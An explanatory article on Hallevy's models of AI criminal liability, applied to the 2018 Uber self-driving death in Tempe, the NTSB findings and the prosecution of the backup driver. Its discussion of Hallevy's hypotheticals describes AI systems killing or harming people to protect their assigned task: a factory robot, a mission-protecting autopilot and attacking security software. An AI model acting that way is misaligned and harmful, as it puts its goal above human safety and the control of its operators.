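# Gabriel Hallevy's models of criminal liability and the 2018 Uber self-driving death in Tempe

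## Hallevy's three models before the crash, 2010 to March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising the car as its backup driver, according to the human-factors website Visual Expert. The death gave lawyers a real case to test theories against about who commits the crime when a machine causes the harm. Ken-Dror Feldman (2019), in *Killer cars?*, later examined crashes of this kind using three models that Gabriel Hallevy had proposed in 2010.

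Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, set out the models in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), an article in the *Akron Intellectual Property Journal*. Müslüm Fincan, a lawyer, later translated it into Turkish as *YAPAY ZEKAYA SAHİP VARLIKLARIN CEZAİ SORUMLULUĞU* (2018). The article is about artificial intelligence in general, with almost nothing on cars. Hallevy starts from an analogy with corporations. People once feared that corporations could do harm on a large scale and escape the law, and that fear eased considerably once criminal law applied to them too. Hallevy wanted to find out whether applying existing criminal law to AI could ease similar fears.

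The article opens with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. As Hallevy tells it, a robot mistook a 37-year-old worker for a threat to its task and calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into a neighbouring machine. It did so with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and then resumed its work. Hallevy took the story from a 2009 robotics paper by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun. Industrial arms of that period repeated programmed movements and did not reason about threats. The story is therefore safer to treat as a hypothetical than as a record of the accident, and it is a useful hypothetical because nobody in it wanted the worker to die.

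### The two parts of an offence

A crime ordinarily has two parts, and a prosecutor must normally prove both. *Actus reus* is the act, omission or result that the law forbids. *Mens rea* is the mental part, which may be intention, knowledge, recklessness or criminal negligence. Strict liability offences, such as speeding in many places, require proof only of the *actus reus*.

Criminal negligence means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Hallevy uses a looser definition, under which a negligent person did not know about the offence but, as a reasonable person, should have known. Under either definition, someone can be guilty without wanting or expecting any harm, because the fault lies in what they failed to notice.

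Hallevy holds that these two parts are sufficient for criminal liability, whether of a human being, a company or a machine. A spider can move but cannot form mens rea, so its bite is not a crime. A parrot can repeat an insult but cannot meet the mental part of defamation. The three models are ways of establishing both parts when an AI system has committed the physical act, and they differ over whose mind supplies the mental part.

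### The perpetration-via-another model

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent agent, someone who carries out an offence without the mental state needed to be guilty of it. If an adult sends a small child to take a wallet, the adult is guilty of the theft. In his perpetration-via-another model, Hallevy treats the AI system as the innocent agent.

The offender might then be either the programmer or the user. In Hallevy's first example, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory at night, when nobody is there. In the second, a user buys a servant robot that obeys every order from its master, and tells it to attack anyone who enters the house. In each case the robot, rather than the human, performs the act that the law of arson or assault forbids, but the robot has no mens rea. The model combines the human's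 intent with the robot's act, and a court would treat the act as if the human had performed it. For this purpose, Hallevy sees no legal difference between a robot, a burglar's screwdriver and a dog that attacks on its owner's command.

The model therefore requires a guilty intent to join to the act. Hallevy says that it does not suit cases in which a system commits an offence that nobody wrote its software to commit. It also does not suit a system that "decides" to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience or knowledge, or one that is only a "semi-innocent" agent, somewhere between a tool and a culprit. It works best for older, simpler systems, and for advanced ones when the human does not use their advanced abilities.

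The factory death falls outside the model because nobody built or used the robot to kill the worker. Most accidents will fall outside it too, however careless the people who built or used the machine may have been.

### The natural-probable-consequence model

To cover offences that no human intended, Hallevy borrows from the law on accomplices, who encourage or help someone else to commit an offence. Many American courts have held accomplices liable for more than the offence they agreed to. When two people plan a burglary and one attacks the householder, the other may also be liable for the attack if it was a natural and probable consequence of the plan. Hallevy extends this idea to programmers and users who are deeply involved in an AI system's daily work but do not plan to commit any offence through it.

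His main example is an autopilot that a programmer has designed to protect the flight mission. The human pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back to base. The software classifies this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, perhaps by cutting off the pilot's air or firing the ejector seat. The programmer did not mean to kill anyone, yet the software ran as written. In another example, security software meant to protect a computer from online threats starts, after a few days, to enter websites it has marked as dangerous and destroy the software there, which is a computer offence.

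In these cases, the programmer or user is liable because they should have foreseen the offence and prevented it. Hallevy is somewhat inconsistent about whether they must actually have foreseen it. In one sentence he requires programmers and users to *know* that the offence is a natural and probable consequence of what they do, but he then defines negligence by what a reasonable person should have known, and his autopilot example requires no more than that. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove actual knowledge of the danger than to prove that a reasonable engineer would have noticed it.

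Hallevy divides the model into two branches, with very different consequences for the human.

In the negligence branch, the programmer or user was careless but had no criminal purpose. They can be guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough, and only if the legal system has one. The autopilot's programmer could be guilty of negligent homicide where that offence exists, and Hallevy says that this would be the most serious charge available. The programmer could not be guilty of murder or any other offence that requires knowledge or intent. The accomplice doctrine adds little in this branch, since the programmer might be guilty of an ordinary negligence offence without it.

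In the other branch, which is closer to the doctrine's origins, the human did plan a crime, but the AI system departed from the plan. Hallevy's example is a programmer who sets a robot to rob a bank without instructing it to kill, and the robot kills someone who resists. Hallevy thinks negligence is too mild a label for someone who has set a crime in motion. In his view, the programmer should be liable for both the robbery and the killing, and the killing should be treated as an offence of knowledge and intent, even though the programmer never intended a death.

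A case like the factory death belongs in the negligence branch, though Hallevy does not use it to illustrate the model. The programmer of the arm, and perhaps the factory as its user, could be liable if a reasonable person in their position should have foreseen that the arm could treat a worker as an obstacle. The charge could then be no higher than a negligence offence. If the danger was not reasonably foreseeable, no one is liable under the model. The same analysis applies to a road death during the test of a self-driving car, unless someone sent the car out to commit a crime.

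Hallevy says an AI system that is an innocent agent bears no liability itself, and only the human is liable. If the system is more than an innocent agent, it may be liable in its own right, alongside the human.

### The direct liability model

The direct liability model is the most radical of the three because the offender is the AI system itself. Hallevy argues that a system that meets both parts of an offence has committed it, and that no further test applies.

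Hallevy finds the outward part of a crime easy to establish. If a system moves a hydraulic arm and the arm hits a bystander, the movement can count as the act required for assault. Omissions are even easier, because the system only needs to have had a duty to act and failed to do so.

Hallevy accepts that the mental part is the real legal difficulty, and he addresses it by defining mental states by what they do. Knowledge, for him, means receiving factual data through the senses and understanding them. Many AI systems have cameras, microphones and touch sensors, which pass data to a central processor for analysis. Hallevy regards that analysis as parallel to what a human brain does with information from the eyes and ears. Specific intent, the most demanding mental state, is the aim that a particular event should happen. If a programmer gives a system a goal and the system acts to reach it,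 Hallevy counts that as intent. Anyone who thinks that knowing or intending requires more, such as some form of conscious awareness, will reject the model at this step.

Hallevy considers the objection that machines lack love, hatred and jealousy, and replies that few offences require such feelings. An AI system that cannot hate could not be guilty of a hate crime, but most offences require only knowledge or a lesser mental state. He also treats creativity as irrelevant to criminal liability, since even the least creative human being can be a criminal. Yet creativity is one of the five attributes by which he defines an intelligent entity, along with communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the outside world and goal-driven behaviour.

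Hallevy then considers possible defences. Small children escape liability because they cannot tell right from wrong, but he thinks most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. A malfunctioning algorithm might have something like an insanity defence, and a computer virus might have the same legal effect on a machine as drink or drugs have on a person. These comparisons follow from the premise that the elements of criminal law are not specific to humans.

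Hallevy states that an AI system's criminal liability is in addition to that of the programmer or user. A court could apply one, two or all three of his models to the same event. If one AI system programmed another to commit an offence, the second might be an innocent agent, as in the perpetration-via-another model, while the first would be directly liable as the perpetrator behind it. If a human had set the first system to work, that person's liability would be a separate question, depending on their role.

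### From the article to the later books

Hallevy expanded the theory over the next five years. *When Robots Kill* (2013) dealt only with physical robots and homicide. *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) extended the argument to all advanced AI systems and all types of offence. The 2010 models cover programmers and users as possible offenders, and the preface to the 2015 book adds manufacturers. The book's cover text also raises the question of who is liable when an unmanned vehicle has an accident. The addition of manufacturers matters for a company that both develops a vehicle and runs it on public roads.

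The preface is also more guarded about convicting machines than the models alone suggest. Hallevy writes that perhaps the law should not impose criminal liability on technology, or at least not yet, but that unless the basic definitions of criminal law change, "this odd consequence is inevitable." On this reading, the direct liability model is partly a claim about what the existing definitions imply. A reader could accept that claim and conclude that legislators should rewrite the definitions.

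The crash does not seem to have changed Hallevy's theory. Fifteen months later, his *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019) presented the same three models, one slightly renamed as "perpetration-by-another", and explained how they fit together. The abstract does not mention Tempe. When Hallevy published the paper in a conference volume in 2024, the newest works in its reference list were his own books from 2015.

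### Kingston's restatement

The last notable use of the models before the crash was in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, a paper by John Kingston of the University of Brighton that went online in February 2018. Kingston (2018) begins with a scenario from a 2016 article in *IEEE Spectrum* in which a self-driving car on city streets strikes and kills a pedestrian for the first time, in 2023. He asks which laws would apply. The *Spectrum* article was about civil claims, and its author argued that courts should handle such deaths as negligence cases, as they would with a human driver, and not as claims over faulty product design. Kingston added criminal liability, relying on Hallevy's models by name.

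In his version, Kingston moves the factory robot from the opening of Hallevy's article into the natural-probable-consequence model, which he says covers a program that was intended for good purposes but is activated inappropriately and performs a criminal action. He also sets a stricter condition for liability. Users or (more probably) programmers might be liable if they *knew* that an offence was a natural, probable consequence of their program or of how they used it. This follows the stricter of Hallevy's two formulas and, taken literally, would leave almost nothing of the negligence branch. But in his conclusion Kingston extends liability to anyone who "might have foreseen" the product being used as it was, which is much closer to Hallevy's standard of what a person should have known.

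In a natural-probable-consequence case, Kingston expects liability to fall on those who programmed the system, sold it or provided it as a service. He considers users a less likely target, except where the product's instructions explained "in unusual detail" what the system could not do and what might happen if someone misused it. The reasoning again depends on foresight, because the people who build and sell a system are usually better placed to know where it fails, and a user can foresee a failure only if someone has explained it. Kingston was thinking of a purchaser with a set of instructions. An employee whose job is to watch the road and take over from the software is a different kind of user, and may have been given a good deal of explanation.

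Much of the rest of the paper discusses what such an explanation would have to cover. Kingston writes that AI systems lack general knowledge and cope badly with situations nobody has programmed them for. A human driver slows down outside a school at the end of the day because children may run out from behind parked cars. An automated car would do so only if it had a specific rule, or a set of general rules about unusually hazardous places. Kingston's examples date from a time when many AI systems ran on hand-written rules, but he defines AI broadly, as any system that can recognise a situation and recommend or take an action in response. Whatever the technology, the better known a weakness is, the harder it is for the people who know about it to say that they could not have foreseen the result.

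Kingston is more cautious than Hallevy about direct liability. He doubts that AI programs will break laws that require knowledge of a criminal act, but thinks it very possible that they will break laws with a reasonable-person standard and almost certain that they will break strict liability laws. If a self-driving car exceeded the speed limit, the law might, under Hallevy's theory, hold the driving program itself liable. Kingston adds that the programmer is likely to be found at fault in such a case, though he thinks the fault could also lie with the program's designer, the expert who supplied its knowledge, or the manager who appointed someone inadequate to one of those jobs.

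In March 2018, days before the Tempe crash, *MIT Technology Review* brought the paper to a wider audience with an article that asked readers to imagine a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

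## The crash and the decision not to charge Uber, 2018 to 2019

Days after that article appeared, Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. on a Sunday, at a spot with no crosswalk. The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of crashes but does not decide criminal guilt. The board's investigators had the car's sensor data, video of the backup driver and streaming records from her phone account, and could time most events to a fraction of a second.

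### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the self-driving system, tested it on an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe. The group had fitted the Volvo with radar, cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) and its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the software had been driving for the last 19.

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

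| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
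| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore repeatedly treated her as an object standing still or moving along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously tracked that person as a pedestrian.

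At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that to work, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had built in a delay for this situation, which it called "action suppression". If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, the software held off braking for one second. In that time it could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the driver could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver got no warning when the delay began.

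After the delay, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed slightly as it approached a planned right turn.

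The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they may overstate how well the system would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

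About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez glanced towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and did not look up until about 1 second before impact. She had spent 34 percent of the car's moving time on public roads looking towards that spot. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

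### First reactions

Some people saw Uber as a possible defendant from the first day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had signed an executive order on self-driving vehicles on 1 March 2018. A spokesman for the governor told the *Phoenix New Times* that a company would be responsible if its vehicle negligently killed someone during testing, and the newspaper reported that the company could be criminally liable in the same way as a person. Chamberlain (2018), in *Self-driving Uber crash could open the company to criminal charges*, repeated this for Fox News the day after the crash. But the order did little to change Uber's position, because it required companies testing with someone in the car to follow existing law, and required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody inside. Any charge against Uber would have had to come from Arizona's ordinary criminal law.

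In *Self-Driving Uber Finally Kills Somebody*, published in Above the Law on 19 March 2018, the lawyer and commentator Elie Mystal listed Uber, the operator and the pedestrian as candidates for blame. He wanted the law to punish the owners of self-driving cars that kill, but wrote, "I fear a lot of judges will put this on the operator". He reasoned that courts would try to make a new technology resemble something old, and a person behind a steering wheel is a familiar kind of defendant. He added that the operator probably could not pay damages, but "we can always send him to jail".

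Mystal does not use Hallevy's models, and his article is more about civil liability than crime. His prediction that the blame would fall on Vasquez was largely right. She later pleaded guilty to a felony, as Widen and Koopman noted in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). But he expected a judge to choose between her and Uber, and that never happened because prosecutors had already ruled out charging the company.

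Another early response put less weight on the driver's personal fault. The Hebrew University's *Several Thoughts Following the Fatal Uber Accident in Tempe* (April 2018) pointed to the "almost predictable failure" of the human driver. It did not apply Hallevy's models either, but if the failure was predictable, the company should have to explain why it relied on the driver not to fail.

### Sheila Polk's letter

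Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose county attorney would normally have decided whether to bring charges. But the county had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*. The case went to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a possible conflict of interest, and the county attorney there, Sheila Polk, agreed to review it only to decide whether to charge.

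Polk announced her decision in a short letter to the Maricopa County Attorney dated 4 March 2019, almost a year after the crash. Polk (2019) wrote that, after a thorough review of the evidence, "there is no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her decision removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County for further review.

Polk also advised more investigation of the driver. Her office had concluded that the collision video probably did not accurately show what had happened, and she recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when, given the car's speed and the lighting. Polk does not mention Hallevy, but asking what Vasquez should have seen applies a negligence standard much like the one his natural-probable-consequence model applies to programmers and users.

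Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber. She may have thought that nobody at the company had been criminally negligent. She may instead have thought that somebody had been, but that the law did not let her attribute that person's fault to the corporation, or that the evidence was too weak to take to a jury. These explanations have different implications for Hallevy's theory, and the letter does not show which is right. Her conclusion covered only "the Uber corporation". She did not mention the engineers who wrote the software or the managers who ran the tests, although Hallevy's 2010 article is mainly about individual programmers and users.

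Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and declined to comment on the letter, according to Meyer's *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (2019).

The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings. By then, the board's only published account of the crash sequence was its four-page *Preliminary Report* (2018), released in May 2018. The report revealed that Uber had disabled emergency braking manoeuvres while the computer was driving and relied on the driver to step in. It also recorded Vasquez's statement that neither of her phones had been in use before the crash. In June 2018 the Tempe police released evidence that she had been streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show. The public therefore knew much more about what Vasquez had been doing than about how Uber had supervised her. Polk did not list the evidence her office reviewed,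 so the office may have known more.

### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip.

It then named three failings at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group that contributed to the crash:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
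- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Most of the evidence on risk assessment concerned gaps that the company could have anticipated. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them, but its software made no allowance for jaywalking. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will make mistakes, but criticized Uber for removing safeguards that might have caught them, including the Volvo's own emergency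 braking.

One of those safeguards was a second employee in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber tested with two people, one to watch the road and another to record how the system behaved. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars.

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely. It gets worse as the machine improves, because failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber knew that some operators used their phones at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its ban on phone use, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone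 had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

Federal regulations keep the board's investigations separate from questions of legal liability. In its reports, "probable cause" means the most direct explanation of a crash, not the grounds for an arrest. A prosecutor could not take the probable-cause finding as proof that Vasquez was criminally negligent, or treat Uber's place among the contributing factors as a reason to clear the company. But the findings bear directly on whether Uber should have foreseen a death, the central question in the natural-probable-consequence model. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

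### Ken-Dror Feldman's essay

The clearest application of Hallevy's models to this kind of crash is an essay by Ken-Dror Feldman, the legal supervisor of a law and technology clinic at the University of Haifa. It was published on 14 May 2019, between Polk's letter and the NTSB's findings. The essay names five possible offenders: the user, the software company, the car manufacturer, the car itself and a hacker.

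Ken-Dror Feldman takes the three models from another of Hallevy's articles, "I, Robot – I, Criminal", but also tests whether convicting a particular offender would serve the purposes of criminal law. Hallevy's 2010 account does not require this test. The purposes listed in the essay are proportionate punishment, general deterrence, rehabilitation and the education of the offender.

The direct liability model fails this test, at least for now. A car cannot feel or fear punishment, so almost none of the usual reasons for punishing apply. Ken-Dror Feldman sees one "slight justification", which is that the authorities could shut the car down as a kind of death penalty while engineers fixed the same fault in other cars. That might count as proportionate punishment, but it closely resembles a product recall, which needs no criminal trial.

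Human liability depends on how much of the driving the car does itself. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Ken-Dror Feldman would not prosecute a passenger at level 5, who has no control over the car and may be a child, drunk or unable to drive. The manufacturer or the software company is a more logical defendant if something is wrong with the car. The owner is liable only for installing unverified software or hardware, or for failing to install updates, and only if the result fits the natural-probable-consequence model. If someone hacks the car, the hacker is liable, and a software designer who did not use the best available security may be too.

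At levels 3 and 4, Ken-Dror Feldman assumes that an alert, licensed driver must still be on board to handle difficult situations. Existing criminal law therefore applies, and the driver is liable. The driver can argue that they had no criminal intent and were not negligent, that they did not have enough time to act, or that someone had hacked the car. Prosecutors can also charge the manufacturer or the software company alongside the driver if its acts or omissions caused the offence.

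Ken-Dror Feldman describes the defences as things that the driver or company "can still prove", but in an American criminal trial the prosecution would generally have to prove negligence. The essay also oversimplifies level 4. A finished level 4 car does not need a human ready to take over within the area and conditions it was built for. The NTSB described level 4 as the intended level of Uber's system, but the system was unfinished, and Vasquez had to watch the road because Uber was still testing it. The essay's conclusion about drivers applies to her because of her job, regardless of the car's level.

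The essay gives few facts about the Tempe crash. It refers to "the accident in Arizona" and to a pedestrian who crossed the road, and the archived version of Ken-Dror Feldman's text links to one news story about the crash. The essay does not discuss the phone, the braking delay or the disabled Volvo system, and it does not mention Polk's decision, which was ten weeks old. If the scheme is applied to what the NTSB later found, Vasquez would be liable unless one of the defences succeeded. A claim that she had too little time would conflict with the board's estimate that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds. Uber would also remain a possible defendant.

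### Why no one could have charged the car

Ken-Dror Feldman rejects the direct liability model on the basis of the purposes of punishment. Neither Ken-Dror Feldman nor Hallevy tests the model against the car's data, but the NTSB's timeline makes it possible to try. The external element of the offence is easy to establish, since the car struck and killed Herzberg. The mental element is much harder to establish, even under Hallevy's undemanding definition of knowledge, because for most of the approach the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle or an unknown object that was not in the car's way.

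By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a bicycle directly ahead and registered that a collision was imminent. A generous reading of Hallevy's definition could count that as knowledge. But the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set, and the software delayed braking because Uber had programmed it to. Negligence might fit better, since the software had failed for more than four seconds to register a serious danger, but a court would need a standard for what a reasonable driving system should have detected, and federal regulators had not set one.

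The model is most attractive when a machine's behaviour cannot be traced to any human mistake. In *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (Marquette Law School, 2020), the law professor Alexander Lemann argued that Tempe was not such a case. He wrote that the NTSB had found "obviously negligent programming decisions made by ordinary humans", such as ignoring jaywalkers and discarding an object's history whenever its classification changed. He was responding to scholars who had suggested that judges and juries would be unable to understand crashes caused by algorithms. Lemann was writing about civil liability and did not use Hallevy's models.

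Arizona prosecutors could not use the model. Criminal liability in the state falls on a "person", which Arizona's *Revised Statutes §13-105 Definitions* (2005) defines as a human being and, where the context requires, a body such as a corporation, partnership or government. The definition covers companies but does not mention machines, so Polk could consider charging Uber but not its car. The same section defines an offence as conduct for which the law provides a sentence of imprisonment or a fine, and a car can neither be imprisoned nor pay a fine.

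Arizona later came closer to treating driving software as a legal actor. In 2021 its legislature wrote much of Ducey's 2018 order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The law, as published by FindLaw, treats an engaged driving system as the "driver or operator" when assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. But under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, when a fully autonomous vehicle breaks those laws, the citation or other penalty can go to the person who submitted the required written statement for it.

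## The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, 2020 to 2023

In her letter, Sheila Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and advised further investigation of the driver. In August 2020 county prosecutors took their evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether the prosecution's evidence justifies a charge. The jurors indicted Vasquez. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Houck's post for the *Arizona State Law Journal*, dates the charge of negligent homicide to 15 September 2020. Nobody else faced a criminal charge over Herzberg's death.

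### What prosecutors had to prove

In Arizona, a person commits negligent homicide by causing someone's death through criminal negligence. Prosecutors had to prove causation, which meant showing at least that Herzberg would not have died but for Vasquez's conduct. They also had to prove negligence, which Arizona law measures against the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The two sides disagreed about whether that situation was that of an ordinary motorist or of someone supervising a self-driving car.

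The indictment also alleged that Vasquez had used a dangerous instrument, presumably the car. With that allegation she faced four to eight years in prison, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a feature based partly on interviews with her. KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* gives a minimum of one year, apparently for negligent homicide without that allegation.

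### The state's case

Prosecutors argued that Vasquez had been watching *The Voice* instead of the road. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone started streaming the programme after 9:16 p.m. and stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. The police compared those records with video from the camera facing her. Wired reported that her downward glances averaged 2.56 seconds, but on an earlier lap she had looked down for more than 26 seconds on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

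Detective Kasey Marsland of the Tempe police told the grand jury that Vasquez had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times and sometimes smiled or laughed as she did so. This summary of his testimony comes from *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter in which Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), asked prosecutors to drop the case.

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that it would have been difficult to avoid with either a human or a computer driving. But by June 2018 her department had concluded that it was "entirely avoidable" and that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching.

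The 42-foot figure depends heavily on how fast a driver reacts. Marsland assumed that Vasquez could have begun responding when the car was 143 feet from Herzberg and traveling at 43.5 mph, and that it needed about 69 feet to stop under full braking. At that speed, a car covers about 64 feet per second. A driver who reacts in half a second stops about 42 feet before reaching Herzberg. A driver who takes 1.25 seconds needs 148 feet to stop and hits her at about 12 mph.

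Kratter and Morrison write in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that Marsland's report contained both calculations. He told the grand jury that he had used 1.25 seconds, the upper end of the published range of reaction times, but his conclusion rested on the half-second figure. If that is right, the jurors heard a more confident opinion than his calculations supported.

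However, the motion also relies on an NTSB estimate that helps the prosecution. The NTSB estimated that Herzberg was 243 feet away when an attentive driver would first have noticed her. Given Marsland's braking distance, a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have stopped about 95 feet short of her.

### The motion to return the case to the grand jury

Kratter and Morrison filed the motion on 5 July 2021. They asked the court to send the case back for a new decision on whether to charge Vasquez, arguing that prosecutors had presented false testimony and withheld evidence in her favour. These are the defence's allegations, and no trial tested them.

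The lawyers' most important claim was that the police had confused two phones. Vasquez had a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. They said that the video showed her putting the black phone near her right knee, and that data the police extracted showed that only the gold phone had Hulu. After the crash she reached towards the passenger seat for the gold phone and made a call. On this account, she had been listening to *The Voice* through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed, and looking down at work messages on Slack, which Uber required operators to monitor during their shifts. The lawyers added that Uber let operators look away for up to five seconds at a time to do tasks.

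This account would seriously damage the state's theory, but it has problems. Vasquez told NTSB investigators in April 2018 that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, Wired reported. She also said she had been looking at Uber's tablet, not at Slack. The lawyers had no record of her reading Slack messages, which they attributed to the limits of the police's extraction software. Even if she was reading them, a five-second allowance would not cover the 26-second look on the earlier lap.

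According to the motion, prosecutors also did not present the NTSB's report or explain automation complacency to the grand jury. They did not say that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, or that Uber had recently removed the second employee from its cars. Marsland did mention that the Volvo's own safety systems were off, but not that Volvo believed they would probably have prevented the collision. The lawyers say Uber had told operators that those systems were always on, so Vasquez thought she had them as a backup.

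They also objected that prosecutors had let jurors judge Vasquez as the driver of a conventional car. When asked about Volvo's technology, Marsland said that he was mostly concerned with "what we expect of most people", and that most people did not have that technology.

Much of the evidence on Uber's safety culture came from a technical program manager at the company, who called the Tempe police after the crash. In a recorded 48-minute call, he told a detective that Uber had switched to single operators without an approved safety assessment, and that some operators had fallen asleep in the cars. He said that two years before the crash he had suggested ways to keep operators attentive, and that Uber had rejected them. He also said that engineers had built an alert for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, then removed it. According to the motion, he warned police that Uber was "very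 clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility."

Wired found other evidence that people inside Uber had seen the danger. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving-truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators, said the switch to one operator per car had made his colleagues "very uneasy". Uber denied that cost was a factor in the change.

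Vasquez's lawyers overstated some of their claims in the motion. They wrote that the NTSB had found any inattention to be a direct result of Uber's negligence, whereas the board had listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. They also argued that if inattention is a typical effect of automation, it cannot by definition be a gross deviation from reasonable care. But a common failure can still be a serious one, and a jury would have had to consider how long and how often Vasquez looked away.

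Prosecutors replied that they did not have to tell a grand jury about every theory that might help Vasquez, and that she could present her "alternative account of the events" at trial. Under Arizona law, they must present evidence that favors the accused only if it is "clearly exculpatory," meaning strong enough to deter grand jurors from finding grounds for a charge. The argument about the phones comes closer to that standard than the evidence about Uber, because proof that the company was at fault would not show that Vasquez was innocent.

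The court's ruling on the motion is hard to find, but the indictment still stood on 13 June 2022, when Kratter and Morrison wrote to the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, demanding that she dismiss it. The two sides had already held a settlement conference with Judge David Garbarino. According to the letter, the judge pressed prosecutors there about the phones, and one prosecutor answered only that it was the "defense's position" that Vasquez was not watching Hulu.

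### The guilty plea

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Morrison told the judge that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

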